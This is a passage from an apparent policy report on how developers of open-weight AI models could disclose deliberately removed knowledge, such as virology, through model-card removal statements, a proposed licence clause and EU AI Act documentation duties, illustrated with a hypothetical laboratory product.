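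| Uranium checkpoint | Uranium | RMU, with settings | MMLU down 2.6 points, "SimDom" down 30 | 54 per cent accuracy after relearning, effort not stated |

The table shows that much of the needed information already exists for some models, though it may be in a research paper rather than the model card. The uranium checkpoint shows that an individual can publish before-and-after scores for a removal.

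### What the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework asks for

In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI published a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. It places a model in a green, yellow or red zone according to how much risk remains after the developer has applied safeguards. Even for green-zone models, which developers can release fully, Tse and colleagues recommend detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data so that outside researchers can study them.

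The framework's most specific recommendation for cards concerns internal reasoning, the text some models generate before they answer. It recommends that developers disclose whether the model uses such reasoning, whether safety monitoring covers all of it or only the final answer, and what risk remains. The framework has no equivalent recommendation for removed knowledge, even though it recommends filtering as one of the most durable defences.

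Tse and colleagues also say that filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. This summarizes several studies fairly, but it leaves out related tasks, where side effects are more likely.

The framework also lists the changes that a developer should expect other people to make to a model, including fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantisation, distillation and merging. In a removal statement, the developer could report a result for each change or admit that it has none. The framework asks developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the later training, the architecture, the tools the model can use or the release method. Developers could follow the same rule for removal statements, so that nobody applies old results to a new version.

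### Formats that software can read

If the main facts of a removal statement are also machine-readable, a company can search for them before choosing a model, and software can copy them to the next model in the chain.

Hugging Face already provides part of what this requires. The header of a model card can name the base model and state whether the new model is an adapter (a small set of added weights) or a fine-tuned, merged or quantised version. The laboratory firm could follow these links from parent to parent back to the original developer's card. But the links depend on what each developer chooses to enter, and they name the parent's page without specifying a version. If an upstream developer later replaces the files on that page, the link will lead to weights that the downstream developer never used.

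The header also accepts free-form tags, so a developer could add "virology-removed" today without anyone's permission. But a search for that tag would miss a model tagged "bio-filtered". Developers and platforms would need to agree on a short list of standard tags.

Software companies list a product's components in a bill of materials, so that when someone finds a flaw in a component, they can check which products contain it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models. SPDX 3.0 has fields for a model's limitations and for how the developer prepared its data, and it can link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. CycloneDX has included a form of model card since version 1.5. It can record the earlier models from which a model was derived. It can also attach a confidence interval to a test result and specify which part of the data the result covers, which would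 suit a separate score for viral diagnostics.

Neither format is designed to record removals, because a bill of materials lists what went into a product. A list of training datasets may name a large collection of web text without mentioning that the developer first deleted the virology material. Unlearning can produce a worse error, because developers often unlearn a concept by training the model further on material about it. The bill might then list a collection of hazardous biology papers as training data, and a reader would conclude that the model knew the subject unusually well. Both formats allow additional information, so a developer can record the removal now, but other people's software won't recognise it without an agreed field.

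The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades a release by which components the developer publishes and under what licences. Its highest class requires the training data and the code that prepared it, which would let an outsider reconstruct a filter. But a developer that removed hazardous material usually has a reason to withhold both. It may therefore be unable to earn a high grade even if it publishes a careful removal statement, and a user could not learn from the grade alone what was removed from the model.

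The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works more on the content of documentation than on file formats. The survey by Chae and colleagues took its categories from NIST's profile of generative AI risks. In 2025 NIST also began a project to draft standards that standards bodies could then develop, including one on documenting models and datasets. A question about deliberate removals would fit in such a standard and would give developers a common definition to follow in any format.

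Chae and colleagues suggest that developers could sign cards cryptographically, so that recipients can check who issued a card and whether anyone has altered it. They also suggest that platforms could automatically carry information about a model's heritage through each round of fine-tuning. A signature would stop someone from deleting an inconvenient sentence and passing the rest off as the original, but it wouldn't make the card's statements true.

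### The fields of a removal statement

A removal statement should have eight fields, which a developer could add to an existing model card.

The target and scope field states the subject and the rule used to decide what to remove. "Virology" alone is too vague, since the filter might have caught only papers on altering viruses or every page that mentions a virus. One example of harmless material that was removed and one of harmless material that was kept would help more than a long definition. The developer should also give the amount removed as a number and as a share of the data.

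In the method field, the developer states whether they filtered the data or used unlearning, and at what stage. If they used unlearning, they should also name the technique and say whether it was meant to undo the influence of particular documents or to stop the model from producing certain output.

Evidence of removal consists of the model's scores before and after removal and the score that guessing would produce. The developer should test with questions it did not use to adjust the removal, because the uranium checkpoint looked much more selective on its training questions. The developer should also state whether it examined only the model's answers or its internal signals as well. A developer that relied on answers alone might have overstated how much Evo 2's filter removed.

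To report side effects, the developer should list the subjects closest to the removed concept and give each a separate score, with the number of questions and a margin of error. General averages can follow. The entry should also describe the comparison model.

The recovery field describes each attempt to restore the ability. It should give the type and amount of data, the number of steps and tokens, the hardware time and price, and the score that counted as success. It should also list failed attempts with their final scores, since a failed attempt may have restored nine-tenths of the ability or none of it.

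In the field for behaviour after fine-tuning and compression, the developer reports how each ordinary change they tested affected the removed and retained abilities. The framework's list of likely changes can serve as a checklist.

The field for withheld items states what the developer has kept back, why, and whom a researcher can ask for access. Without it, a reader cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

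The lineage and version field identifies the weights the statement covers. The developer can publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The field should also name the parent models, list any concepts removed from them, and give the statement's date. The date matters because important evidence can appear after release, as it did for Evo 2.

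Every field in a removal statement needs to distinguish between "we found no effect", "we did not test this" and "we are withholding this". A blank field could mean any of these, and readers are likely to assume it means no effect was found.

Some legal scholars argue that compulsory disclosures often fail because they cost a lot to prepare and crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers, but accept that a template should not overwhelm its readers. A removal statement shouldn't either, so it should open with one or two plain sentences that a busy engineer can use and put the details below them.

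### A worked example

The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues contains enough information to fill in most of the form. The example below is for the 3-billion-parameter model with the broadest filter. The researchers did not release this model, so no downstream user needs the statement, but the example shows what a careful developer could provide. "Agreement" means agreement with laboratory measurements of mutations.

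| Field | Entry | Untested or not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | All viral proteins and their close relatives: 2,363,337 sequences (4.8% of the data), of which 1,928,430 were non-viral relatives | Functions of the non-viral proteins removed: not stated |
| Method | Pretraining data filtering, by species label and similarity to viral sequences | |
| Evidence of removal | Error on hidden amino acids about 0.26 nats higher than in the unfiltered model (5,161 viral sequences); agreement 0.116 lower (18 viral experiments) | Contact prediction: plotted, but no figure stated for this model. Ability to cause harm: untested |
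| Side effects | Error within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model (3,000 non-viral sequences); agreement within 0.010 (36 non-viral experiments) | Non-viral relatives of viral proteins: no separate result. Variation between training runs: untested |
| Recovery tests and cost | Fine-tuning on 434,907 viral sequences. Hidden amino acids, on mainly bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses: 12 to 20 H100-hours, $47 to $79. Mutation effects: $16 to $23 | Direct edits to the weights and supplying viral sequences during use: untested. Cost of finding data: excluded |
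| Behaviour after fine-tuning and compression | Fine-tuning on 122 non-viral experiments closed 63% of the gap in agreement on viral proteins, and 33% on a second set of 16 viral experiments | Compression, merging, pruning and distillation: untested |
| Items withheld and why | Weights, filtered and removed data, and fine-tuning code, because the removal is cheap to reverse | |
| Lineage and version | ESM-2 design, trained from scratch for 150,000 steps on the UniRef50 protein database, release 2021_04; no parent model | Public version identifier: none, as the weights are unreleased |

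Even with a well-documented study, it is easy to enter a figure for the wrong model. The study's most prominent result for mutations in viral proteins, a fall of 0.124 across 31 experiments, comes from a model whose narrower filter removed viral proteins but not their relatives. The stated results for contact prediction at this size come from that model too. A statement that combined these results with the recovery costs above would mix figures from different models. The figure of 0.26 nats is the sum of two differences that the study reports separately, from the unfiltered model to the narrower filter and from there to the broader one. For the 650-million-parameter models, the same addition gives the total that the study states.

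Filling in the form also shows that the study has no separate score for the sequences where a side effect is most likely. More than four-fifths of the sequences this filter removed were non-viral proteins that resembled viral ones. If such proteins make up about 4 per cent of the non-viral test sequences, as they do of the non-viral data, their error could rise by 0.15 nats while the average rose by only 0.006, which is within the reported range. Nothing indicates that this happened, but a biologist working on those proteins would want to check.

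This statement might begin: "We trained this model without viral proteins or similar proteins from other organisms. Do not rely on it for either without further testing. Anyone with suitable data can restore its ability on viral proteins cheaply." For the base model in the laboratory example, it might begin: "We removed virology from the training data, including routine material on diagnostic tests. We have not measured the effect on clinical questions." The second statement reports no test results, but it would have given the firm a reason to test viral diagnostics before selling its product to a hospital.

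## What licences require and disclaim

Anyone who redistributes an open-weight model relies on a licence for permission, so a licence could require them to pass on a removal statement. None of the licences described here does, although some have similar rules about changes, dangers or safeguards.

A licence's conditions bind those who receive the model, but not the developer who grants the licence. In the laboratory example, the developer made the model and chose the terms, so it can't breach them by not disclosing that virology was removed. Someone who removes a concept from another developer's model and republishes it, as the maker of the uranium checkpoint did with Qwen3.5-2B, is a recipient and must meet the original licence's conditions.

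### Notices that something changed

The Apache License 2.0 is the most widely used licence for open-weight models. Anyone who redistributes modified files under it must add "prominent notices stating that You changed the files" to them. The licence does not require them to explain what they changed, why, or with what effect.

Suppose the developer in the laboratory example chose Apache 2.0. The hospital runs the product on its own computers, so the firm is distributing the weights, which it has changed by fine-tuning. The firm can meet the rule with a text file that reads "We changed these files." This notice is true, but the technicians would learn nothing about HIV tests from it. The rule covers only the firm's own changes, so the notice could leave out the developer's filtering even if the firm knew about it. If the firm kept the weights on its own servers and the hospital sent questions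 over the internet, the firm would not be distributing the weights and would not have to give any notice.

Apache 2.0 also requires redistributors to reproduce the attribution notices in a model's NOTICE file, if it has one. A developer could add a statement to that file that concepts were removed, but a redistributor could argue that only the attributions have to stay. Chae and colleagues have drafted a version of Apache 2.0 for models that moves the change notice to the model card, where more people would see it. Redistributors would still only have to state that they changed the model.

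The MIT licence has no rule about changes and only requires redistributors to keep the copyright and permission notice. OpenMDW-1.1, the Linux Foundation's permissive licence for AI models, requires little more. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted it to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that reviews and approves open-source licences, and pointed out that it omits Apache's requirement to give notice of changes. OpenMDW does require redistributors to keep "notices of origin". This might oblige them to keep the part of a removal statement that names the parent model, but probably not the part about side effects.

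### Warnings of danger

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* comes closest to a duty to disclose. It prohibits users of the model from failing to tell end users about "any known dangers of your AI system". The *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 has the same rule.

If the laboratory model came with these terms, the firm would have to warn technicians about viral tests only once it knew that the model got them wrong. A firm that never tested its product would therefore never have to warn them. The developer did know about the gap, but its own policy would not require it to warn anyone. The word "dangers" also leaves out many important gaps. A history model that omits a government's killings misleads its readers, but a court might not call that a danger.

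The licence for Meta's newer open-weight model does not include the rule. Meta released the model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

The OpenRAIL licences, which cover Stable Diffusion among other models, list forbidden uses. Anyone who redistributes a covered model or a derivative must include the same restrictions in their own agreement and tell recipients about them. The Stable Diffusion version forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Under those terms, the hospital would at least receive a list that ruled out the technician's question. But the list would also rule out interpreting blood chemistry, which the product does well, so it would give staff no particular reason to distrust the product's answers about viruses.

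### Bans on restoring what was removed

The Llama 4 policy also forbids people to intentionally remove safety measures or "to enable functionality disabled by Meta". Unlearning plausibly disables an ability, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a filtered model, which never had the ability because it never saw the material. It is also unclear whether someone who restores an ability by accident has broken the rule, because "intentionally" may apply only to removing safety measures. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which incorporates the use policy for that model, Meta may end the licence of anyone in breach, who must then delete the model.

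The October 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement (NVIDIA, 2025) goes further. It automatically ends a user's rights if they reduce the efficacy of any "technical limitation" or safety guardrail in the model without replacing it with a substantially similar one that suits their use. The clause does not mention intent. If missing virology counts as a technical limitation, the laboratory firm may have lost its licence by training the model on manuals with chapters on viral tests. Someone who compressed an unlearned model to 4 bits might also lose theirs, since compression can undo unlearning. Neither user would know this unless the developer had told them about the removal.

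A ban on restoring removed concepts therefore makes disclosure more important, because people cannot follow a limit they don't know about. The ban can also stop an honest firm from restoring harmless knowledge that was lost in the removal. The laboratory firm might want to restore only the guidance on routine diagnosis, but neither the Llama policy nor the NVIDIA agreement distinguishes that from restoring the dangerous material.

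NVIDIA has since loosened its terms. The April 2025 version had no exception for replacement guardrails, the October version added one, and the Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026), released in April 2026, has no guardrail clause. By August, NVIDIA had adopted OpenMDW-1.1 for 19 models. The NVIDIA Community Model License, however, forbids weakening guardrails, so users have to check which licence covers the model they downloaded.

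| Terms | Notice of change | Warning of danger | Ban on restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
| MIT and OpenMDW-1.1 | No | No | No |
| OpenRAIL-M | Yes | No, but use restrictions travel with the model | No |
| Llama 4 | No | Known dangers, to end users | Functionality "disabled by Meta" |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | No | No | Yes, unless a similar guardrail replaces it |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | No | No | No |

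### Disclaimers and who bears the loss

All the licences in the table supply the model "as is" and disclaim warranties, which are promises about quality. In many countries the law adds promises to a sale that the seller never made, for example that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A disclaimer is meant to cancel these implied promises between the parties to the licence. Downloading a free model may not count as a sale, in which case there may be nothing to cancel. Either way, the laboratory firm would struggle to argue that the developer had promised it a model with knowledge of virology.

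OpenMDW-1.1 gives no warranty of "the absence of latent or other defects or errors, whether or not discoverable", wording that closely fits undisclosed concept removal. It also makes the user solely responsible for any investigation of the model.

Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA's agreements exclude liability only as far as the law allows, and they list deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of where the law may not allow it. A developer who knew that a gap was dangerous and concealed it might lose some protection, depending on the country. A specific false statement is also harder to disclaim than silence, so the firm would have a better case if the model card had promised full clinical knowledge than if the card never mentioned the subject.

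Disclaimers can give a developer a self-interested reason to disclose that a concept has been removed. NVIDIA's October 2025 agreement makes users solely responsible for reviewing the documentation, including any note that the model is competent only in a narrow set of tasks. Under these terms, a firm that ignored a removal statement would have little basis for complaining about the missing concept. But if the documentation omits the removal, reviewing it would not tell the firm that the concept is missing.

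The Llama 3.2 licence and both NVIDIA agreements also require users to indemnify the developer against other people's claims arising from their use of the model. If the laboratory model came with such a clause and the patient sued the developer, the developer could ask the firm to pay, even though the developer had known about the gap and the firm had not. A court might refuse to enforce the clause in those circumstances, but the firm, which has only a dozen people, would have to pay lawyers to contest it.

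The hospital's position depends on its own contract with the firm. Apache 2.0 lets the firm offer customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and the firm must then protect the original developers from any resulting claims. The hospital will probably want a warranty, but the firm would be giving one on a model whose gaps it cannot detect. The patient has not agreed to any of these terms, and liability law determines whether the disclaimers affect the patient's claim.

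### Terms that vary from model to model

The terms for several other popular models are no more helpful on concept removal. As of January 2026, the terms of use for Google's Gemma models included a prohibited use policy. Chae and colleagues compared this policy with four others and listed failure to disclose as a violation only for Llama.

DeepSeek's terms depend on the model. Chae and colleagues report that models DeepSeek trained directly come under a DeepSeek licence with use restrictions, while its distilled models come under the MIT licence and the terms of the models they were built from. In September 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded a DeepSeek licence whose only requirement is to keep the copyright and permission notice.

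According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the modified MIT licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 requires products above certain revenue and user thresholds to display the model's name prominently. The name would help a customer find the original model card, but it would not show that concepts had been removed, and a small laboratory supplier would fall below the thresholds.

IntuitionLabs notes that some Mistral models come under a licence that forbids commercial supply without a separate agreement. The laboratory firm would have to negotiate that agreement with the developer and could ask for a written list of removed concepts at the same time, an opportunity few downloaders of free models get.

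### Doubts about enforcement

Open licences depend heavily on copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement, so someone who ignores a licence's conditions may lose that permission, and the owner can then sue. In 2008 a US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Chae and colleagues doubt that it extends to model weights, because copyright requires a human author and an automated training process sets the weights. No court has settled the question. If copyright does not protect weights, copying them is not infringement, and the owner cannot use a copyright claim to enforce the licence's conditions.

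The developer could then rely on contract law, but a contract needs agreement. The Llama 3.2 licence treats either clicking "I Accept" or using the model as agreement. A click is good evidence of agreement, but use alone is weaker because US courts have generally been reluctant to bind people to linked terms that they had no clear notice of. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a court refused to hold an online shopper to terms available only through a link on the site. Llama's rule about known dangers is in a separate policy that the licence incorporates by link, and someone who downloads a compressed copy from a third party may never see either document.

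A use policy can also conflict with the licence it accompanies. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache does not allow extra limits on use and often overrides them. If a developer adds the limits to an open-source licence, it no longer meets the OSI's Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour.

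A valid licence term can be enforced only if someone notices the breach. Recording Law reports that independent researchers identified Kimi K2.5 as the basis of Composer 2, a feature of the code editor Cursor, after Cursor's maker had not disclosed it. An assistant on one hospital's computers does not attract the scrutiny that a product with many users does. Developers have also revealed little about their own enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of ten leading companies in which only three disclosed how they enforced their use policies.

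*Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, in which 95.8 per cent of models labelled as permissively licensed on Hugging Face lacked the licence text that those licences require. If so few people include a standard file, a new rule about removal statements is unlikely to achieve higher compliance without help from the platform.

### The case for permissive terms

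Many developers would prefer to keep disclosure out of licences. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) objects to custom licences that exclude particular users or uses. Dolan adds that academic researchers found it complicated to work out which licence texts applied to which parts of a release. Under a permissive licence, users have little to read and few ways to make a serious mistake. Documentation can then improve without a new licence each time someone designs a better model card.

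Permissive licences also let people repair damage caused by removing a concept. Under Apache 2.0, the laboratory firm could restore the model's knowledge of routine virology without asking permission or risking breach of a guardrail clause.

Chestek (2026), a lawyer replying in the *For Approval* thread, criticised the part of OpenMDW that makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model, because someone might read it as a duty that users can breach. A licensor facing a lawsuit could then end a user's licence for failing to do the impossible, and the user might lose their whole business. Chestek could not think of another widely used open-source licence that requires more than keeping the licence notice, giving attribution and sharing derived works under the same terms (copyleft).

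This is a good argument against vague duties and sudden termination. Under such terms, a developer sued over the missed HIV infection could search the firm's model card for an omission and cancel the firm's licence. The argument that voluntary documentation is enough is weaker. Inkling's card does not make clear whether the developer removed anything, and cards tend to get shorter as models pass from one developer to the next. A licence could help prevent this shortening by requiring redistributors to keep an existing file.

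### A clause that makes the statement travel

The following clause would do that and little else:

> If the Model comes with a file named REMOVALS that describes what its developers deliberately removed, you must include an unaltered copy of the file with any copy of the Model you distribute and any model you distribute that you made by changing or merging the Model's weights. You may add your own statement in a separate file. You lose no rights for omitting the REMOVALS file unless you fail to supply it within 30 days of the Licensor's request. This clause does not restrict any use or modification of the Model.

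In the laboratory example, the firm would receive the file with the weights, and the hospital would receive it with the product. The firm could still put the file in a folder that nobody opens, but the file would name virology, which a notice saying "We changed these files" does not. The 30-day period addresses Chestek's worry about sudden termination. A developer could not use the clause to make everyone distribute an advertisement, because the file has to describe removals.

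The clause appears compatible with the Open Source Definition. It allows people to modify the model and distribute the result, applies to everyone equally and forbids no field of use. Apache 2.0 and MIT already impose similar duties to keep notices. But meeting the definition would not guarantee approval. Fontana (2026), writing from Red Hat in the *For Approval* thread, noted that the OSI may reject a licence for failing to provide "software freedom" even if reviewers cannot identify a specific rule it breaks. Smith (2026) explained in the same thread that the OSI also judges AI licences against its separate Open Source AI Definition.

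Approval could also take a long time. The ModelGo licences, another set written for AI models, first went to the OSI in February 2025 and were still under review in July 2026, as Duan (2026) complained in a message about their third resubmission. Developers need not wait for approval, since many already use licences that the OSI has not approved. But if they added a condition to Apache 2.0, they would have to give the altered text a new name, because it would be a different licence.

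A stronger clause would also require downstream developers to report their own removals. Version 1.1 of the Mozilla Public License, which the OSI approved, is a precedent. It required contributors to document their changes and to include a file describing any legal claim they knew of that might affect users of the code. Version 2.0 dropped both rules in 2012. This history suggests that an open-source licence can include a duty to report known problems, but also that people may tire of it. For removals, the main difficulty would be deciding whether a report was complete, which would bring back the risk of disputes that Chestek describes.

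The clause does not cover distilled models, which may contain none of the original's weights. *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026) proposes a licence that requires a notice on distilled models too. The notice would be useful if gaps pass from teacher to student, but the requirement would be harder to enforce because the developer would have to prove where the training data came from.

The clause has the same weaknesses in court as other licence terms. A developer can reduce doubt about whether people agreed to it by putting it in the licence itself, and a platform can ask people to accept that licence before downloading. Copyright in the removal statement would not help, since someone who omits the statement has not copied it. Even if the clause is valid, the licensor has little to gain from suing over a missing file, and the hospital, which has more at stake, may have no right to enforce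 a licence between two other parties.

A requirement to keep the REMOVALS file would at least be easier to monitor than a ban on particular uses. Software could check whether a published model includes the same file as its declared parent, and the platform could copy the file automatically or hide models that lack it. Chae and colleagues propose similar sanctions by platforms because they do not expect lawsuits to be enough. These measures would not cover products sold privately, such as the laboratory assistant, whose customers would have to know to ask for the file.

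If a developer writes no REMOVALS file, people who redistribute the model have nothing to pass on. The licence could include a promise that the developer has listed every deliberate removal, but that would be a warranty, and current licences are carefully written to avoid warranties. Compelling an unwilling developer to write the file would require a legal duty outside the licence.

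## What transparency law requires

The European Union imposes the broadest legal duty to document AI models. Its AI Act requires developers to describe how they trained a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't. California, New York and Colorado have narrower laws, and China has guidance. None of them has a rule specifically about concept removal, so a developer must report it only if it counts as something the rules cover, such as data curation, a training technique or a limitation.

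### Which models and developers the EU rules cover

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other people can build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

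Developers commonly estimate training computation as 

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training works out the correction. Suppose the base model in the laboratory example has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training then took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, seven times the threshold. By the same estimate, the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations each, less than a quarter of it.

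A DNA model such as Evo 2 generates neither language nor pictures, so it doesn't meet the test, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore probably don't apply to Evo 2 or ESM3-open, even though their developers deliberately left whole classes of virus out of the training data.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. This applies wherever the provider is based, and even if the model is free. A developer who uploads weights to a public repository is a provider, but the company that runs the repository is not. The Act covers only models supplied as part of a commercial activity, so it probably does not apply to a hobbyist or to a student who publishes an unlearned model with a workshop paper.

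### Documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider to prepare two sets of documentation. The first is technical documentation, which the provider must give on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also supply a shorter set to downstream providers, the Act's term for firms that build the model into their own AI systems.

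Annex XI lists what the documentation for regulators must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and how the provider curated its data, such as by cleaning or filtering it. A provider that filtered out virology must therefore report the filtering. The Annex doesn't name unlearning, but unlearning is a training technique and a deliberate design choice, so it belongs in the same document. How much detail the provider must give is less clear, because the list applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*).

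Article 53 also requires this documentation to contain the results of the model's evaluation. If the provider measured side effects or tried to restore the removed concept, those results are part of the evaluation and should be included. For most models, however, the Article does not require such tests, so a provider that never ran them has no such results to report.

The laboratory firm would never see the documentation prepared for regulators. Annex XII entitles it to a separate set, which covers the model's intended tasks, the technical requirements for using it, and the type and origin of the training data. The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that this information includes curation methods and that the provider must supply it without being asked. The developer would therefore have to tell the firm that it filtered the data, but perhaps only in general terms.

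The firm's best argument for more detail is that the documentation's purpose under Article 53 is to provide a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A model that lacks information on when an HIV test becomes reliable has a serious limitation for a firm serving clinical laboratories. The developer could reply that nobody can list every weakness, but that is a poor excuse for not disclosing one it created. The Article also protects trade secrets, which might justify withholding a keyword list but would hardly justify withholding the fact that virology was removed.

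The hospital gets nothing directly from the model's developer under these rules, because it uses a system and does not build one.

### The Code of Practice form

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission and member states have judged adequate. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers both sets of documentation and includes a form that marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

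The form has an entry for data curation, which is intended for downstream providers among others. There the provider gives a general description of how it turned the data it collected into training data. The entry's example of cleaning is filtering out irrelevant content such as advertisements. A developer could write "we removed duplicates, advertising and harmful content" and reasonably believe it had completed the entry. Another entry, for the AI Office alone, covers methods of detecting unsuitable data sources. The form has no entry for unlearning, side effects or recovery, though a provider could describe unlearning in the part on the training process.

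The same chapter also commits signatories to answering questions, which is more useful to the laboratory firm. A downstream provider can request further information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a signatory must normally reply within 14 days. The firm could ask whether the signatory removed any medical or biological subject from the model, and what it measured afterwards. But the firm would already have to suspect a removal to ask this.

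A provider that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act. The Commission expects the provider to explain how its own measures comply, for example by comparing them with the Code, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025.

### The public summary of training content

Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the websites from which the provider collected the most material, and any use of customers' data or synthetic data.

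The template focuses on what went into the model. Its section on data processing covers how the provider respected copyright holders' objections and what it did to remove illegal content, such as sexual images of children. An image company that filtered out such images would therefore have to describe its measures. The developer in the laboratory example could leave out its virology filter, because virology is legal, or mention it in one sentence in the optional space for other information about data processing.

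Like a bill of materials, the summary can mislead readers about unlearning, because it may list papers as ordinary training content when the developer used them to remove a subject.

### Added duties for models with systemic risk

The Act imposes further duties on providers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The laboratory model's training took about one-fourteenth of that amount. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, as Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its training.

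Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Their documentation for the AI Office must also describe their evaluation methods and results, how they looked for limitations, and any adaptations of the model, including fine-tuning. Unlearning is such an adaptation, so the provider must describe it.

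The Code's safety and security chapter comes closest to requiring a recovery test. It lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, and requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the provider releases the model. Signatories must report to the AI Office how their safeguards meet this standard and what their limitations are. A signatory that publishes weights and relies on a filter to keep biological risk acceptable would struggle to explain how the filter meets this standard without trying to restore the removed knowledge. The signatory has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the laboratory firm might not see the results.

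Removing a concept cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk class, because the European Commission treats safeguards as part of managing systemic risk, not as grounds for deciding that a model poses none. A provider that instead argues its model is less capable than the threshold suggests is strongly advised to describe its "data curation and processing techniques". This gives it another chance to report a filter, but again only to the Commission.

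The table sets out what must appear in each document and what only might. It assumes that no exemption applies.

| Document and reader | Filtering | Unlearning | Side effects | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the AI Office | Must | Must, as a training technique | Must if evaluated | Must if evaluated |
| Downstream documentation, for firms building on the model | Must, in general terms | Might | Might, with a strong case for serious known gaps | Might |
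| Summary of training content, for the public | Must for illegal content, otherwise might | Might, through the data used | Not required | Not required |
| Systemic-risk documentation, for the AI Office | Must if it serves as a safeguard | Must | Might, as a limitation | Must in practice for Code signatories that rely on the removal |

### The open-source exemption

Many developers of open-weight models don't have to provide either set of documentation. Article 53 exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk. Providers outside the EU that meet these conditions also don't need to appoint a representative there.

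The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, as Apache 2.0 and MIT do. A non-commercial licence doesn't meet this condition, so the larger FLUX.2 models, which have one, would not qualify. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission, and the European Commission gives such thresholds as an example of a disqualifying term. The provider also can't charge for the model, show paid advertisements on the only site that offers it, or require personal data for anything except the model's security.

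The Commission takes modification to mean the right to alter the model freely. A licence that forbids people to restore a removed concept might fail this condition, and the developer would then have to provide the full documentation. The outcome is uncertain because the guidelines also allow proportionate safety terms, but they describe these as limits on dangerous uses and do not mention limits on changing the weights. The proposed REMOVALS clause is safer because it does not restrict use or modification.

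An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. It must also meet the exemption's condition on usage information, which the Commission says must cover at least the model's "capabilities, and limitations". This condition is the most promising basis in the Act for requiring open-weight developers to disclose removals. A developer who publishes a model without mentioning that it lacks routine virology knowledge has arguably not described its limitations, and so does not qualify for the exemption. But the guidelines set no standard for how specific the description must be, so a model card that mentions "gaps in specialist knowledge" might be enough.

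The exemption covers large companies as well as small ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0 after training it for 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so training used no more than 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The official total could be higher, because the Commission also counts computation spent on generating private synthetic training data. If that total is under the threshold and the Commission hasn't designated the model, OpenAI probably didn't have to provide either set of documentation, and its list of filtered subjects went beyond what the Act required.

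The Act's reason for the exemption is that a model is already highly transparent once its weights, architecture and usage information are public. This argument is weak for concept removal because publishing the weights does not reveal which subjects are missing. The Commission accepts a similar point about copyright, explaining that exempt developers must still publish the training summary because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data. The same reasoning would support requiring these developers to disclose what they removed.

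### When a modifier becomes a provider

A developer that removes a concept from its own model remains the provider, and the Commission treats the altered version as a later stage of the same model. Unless the developer is exempt, it must update the documentation for version 1.0 when it releases, for example, a version 1.1 with virology unlearned.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality ...". An indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

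For the 8-billion-parameter laboratory model, a third of the original computation is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Suppose a third party unlearns virology by training the model on 10 million tokens:

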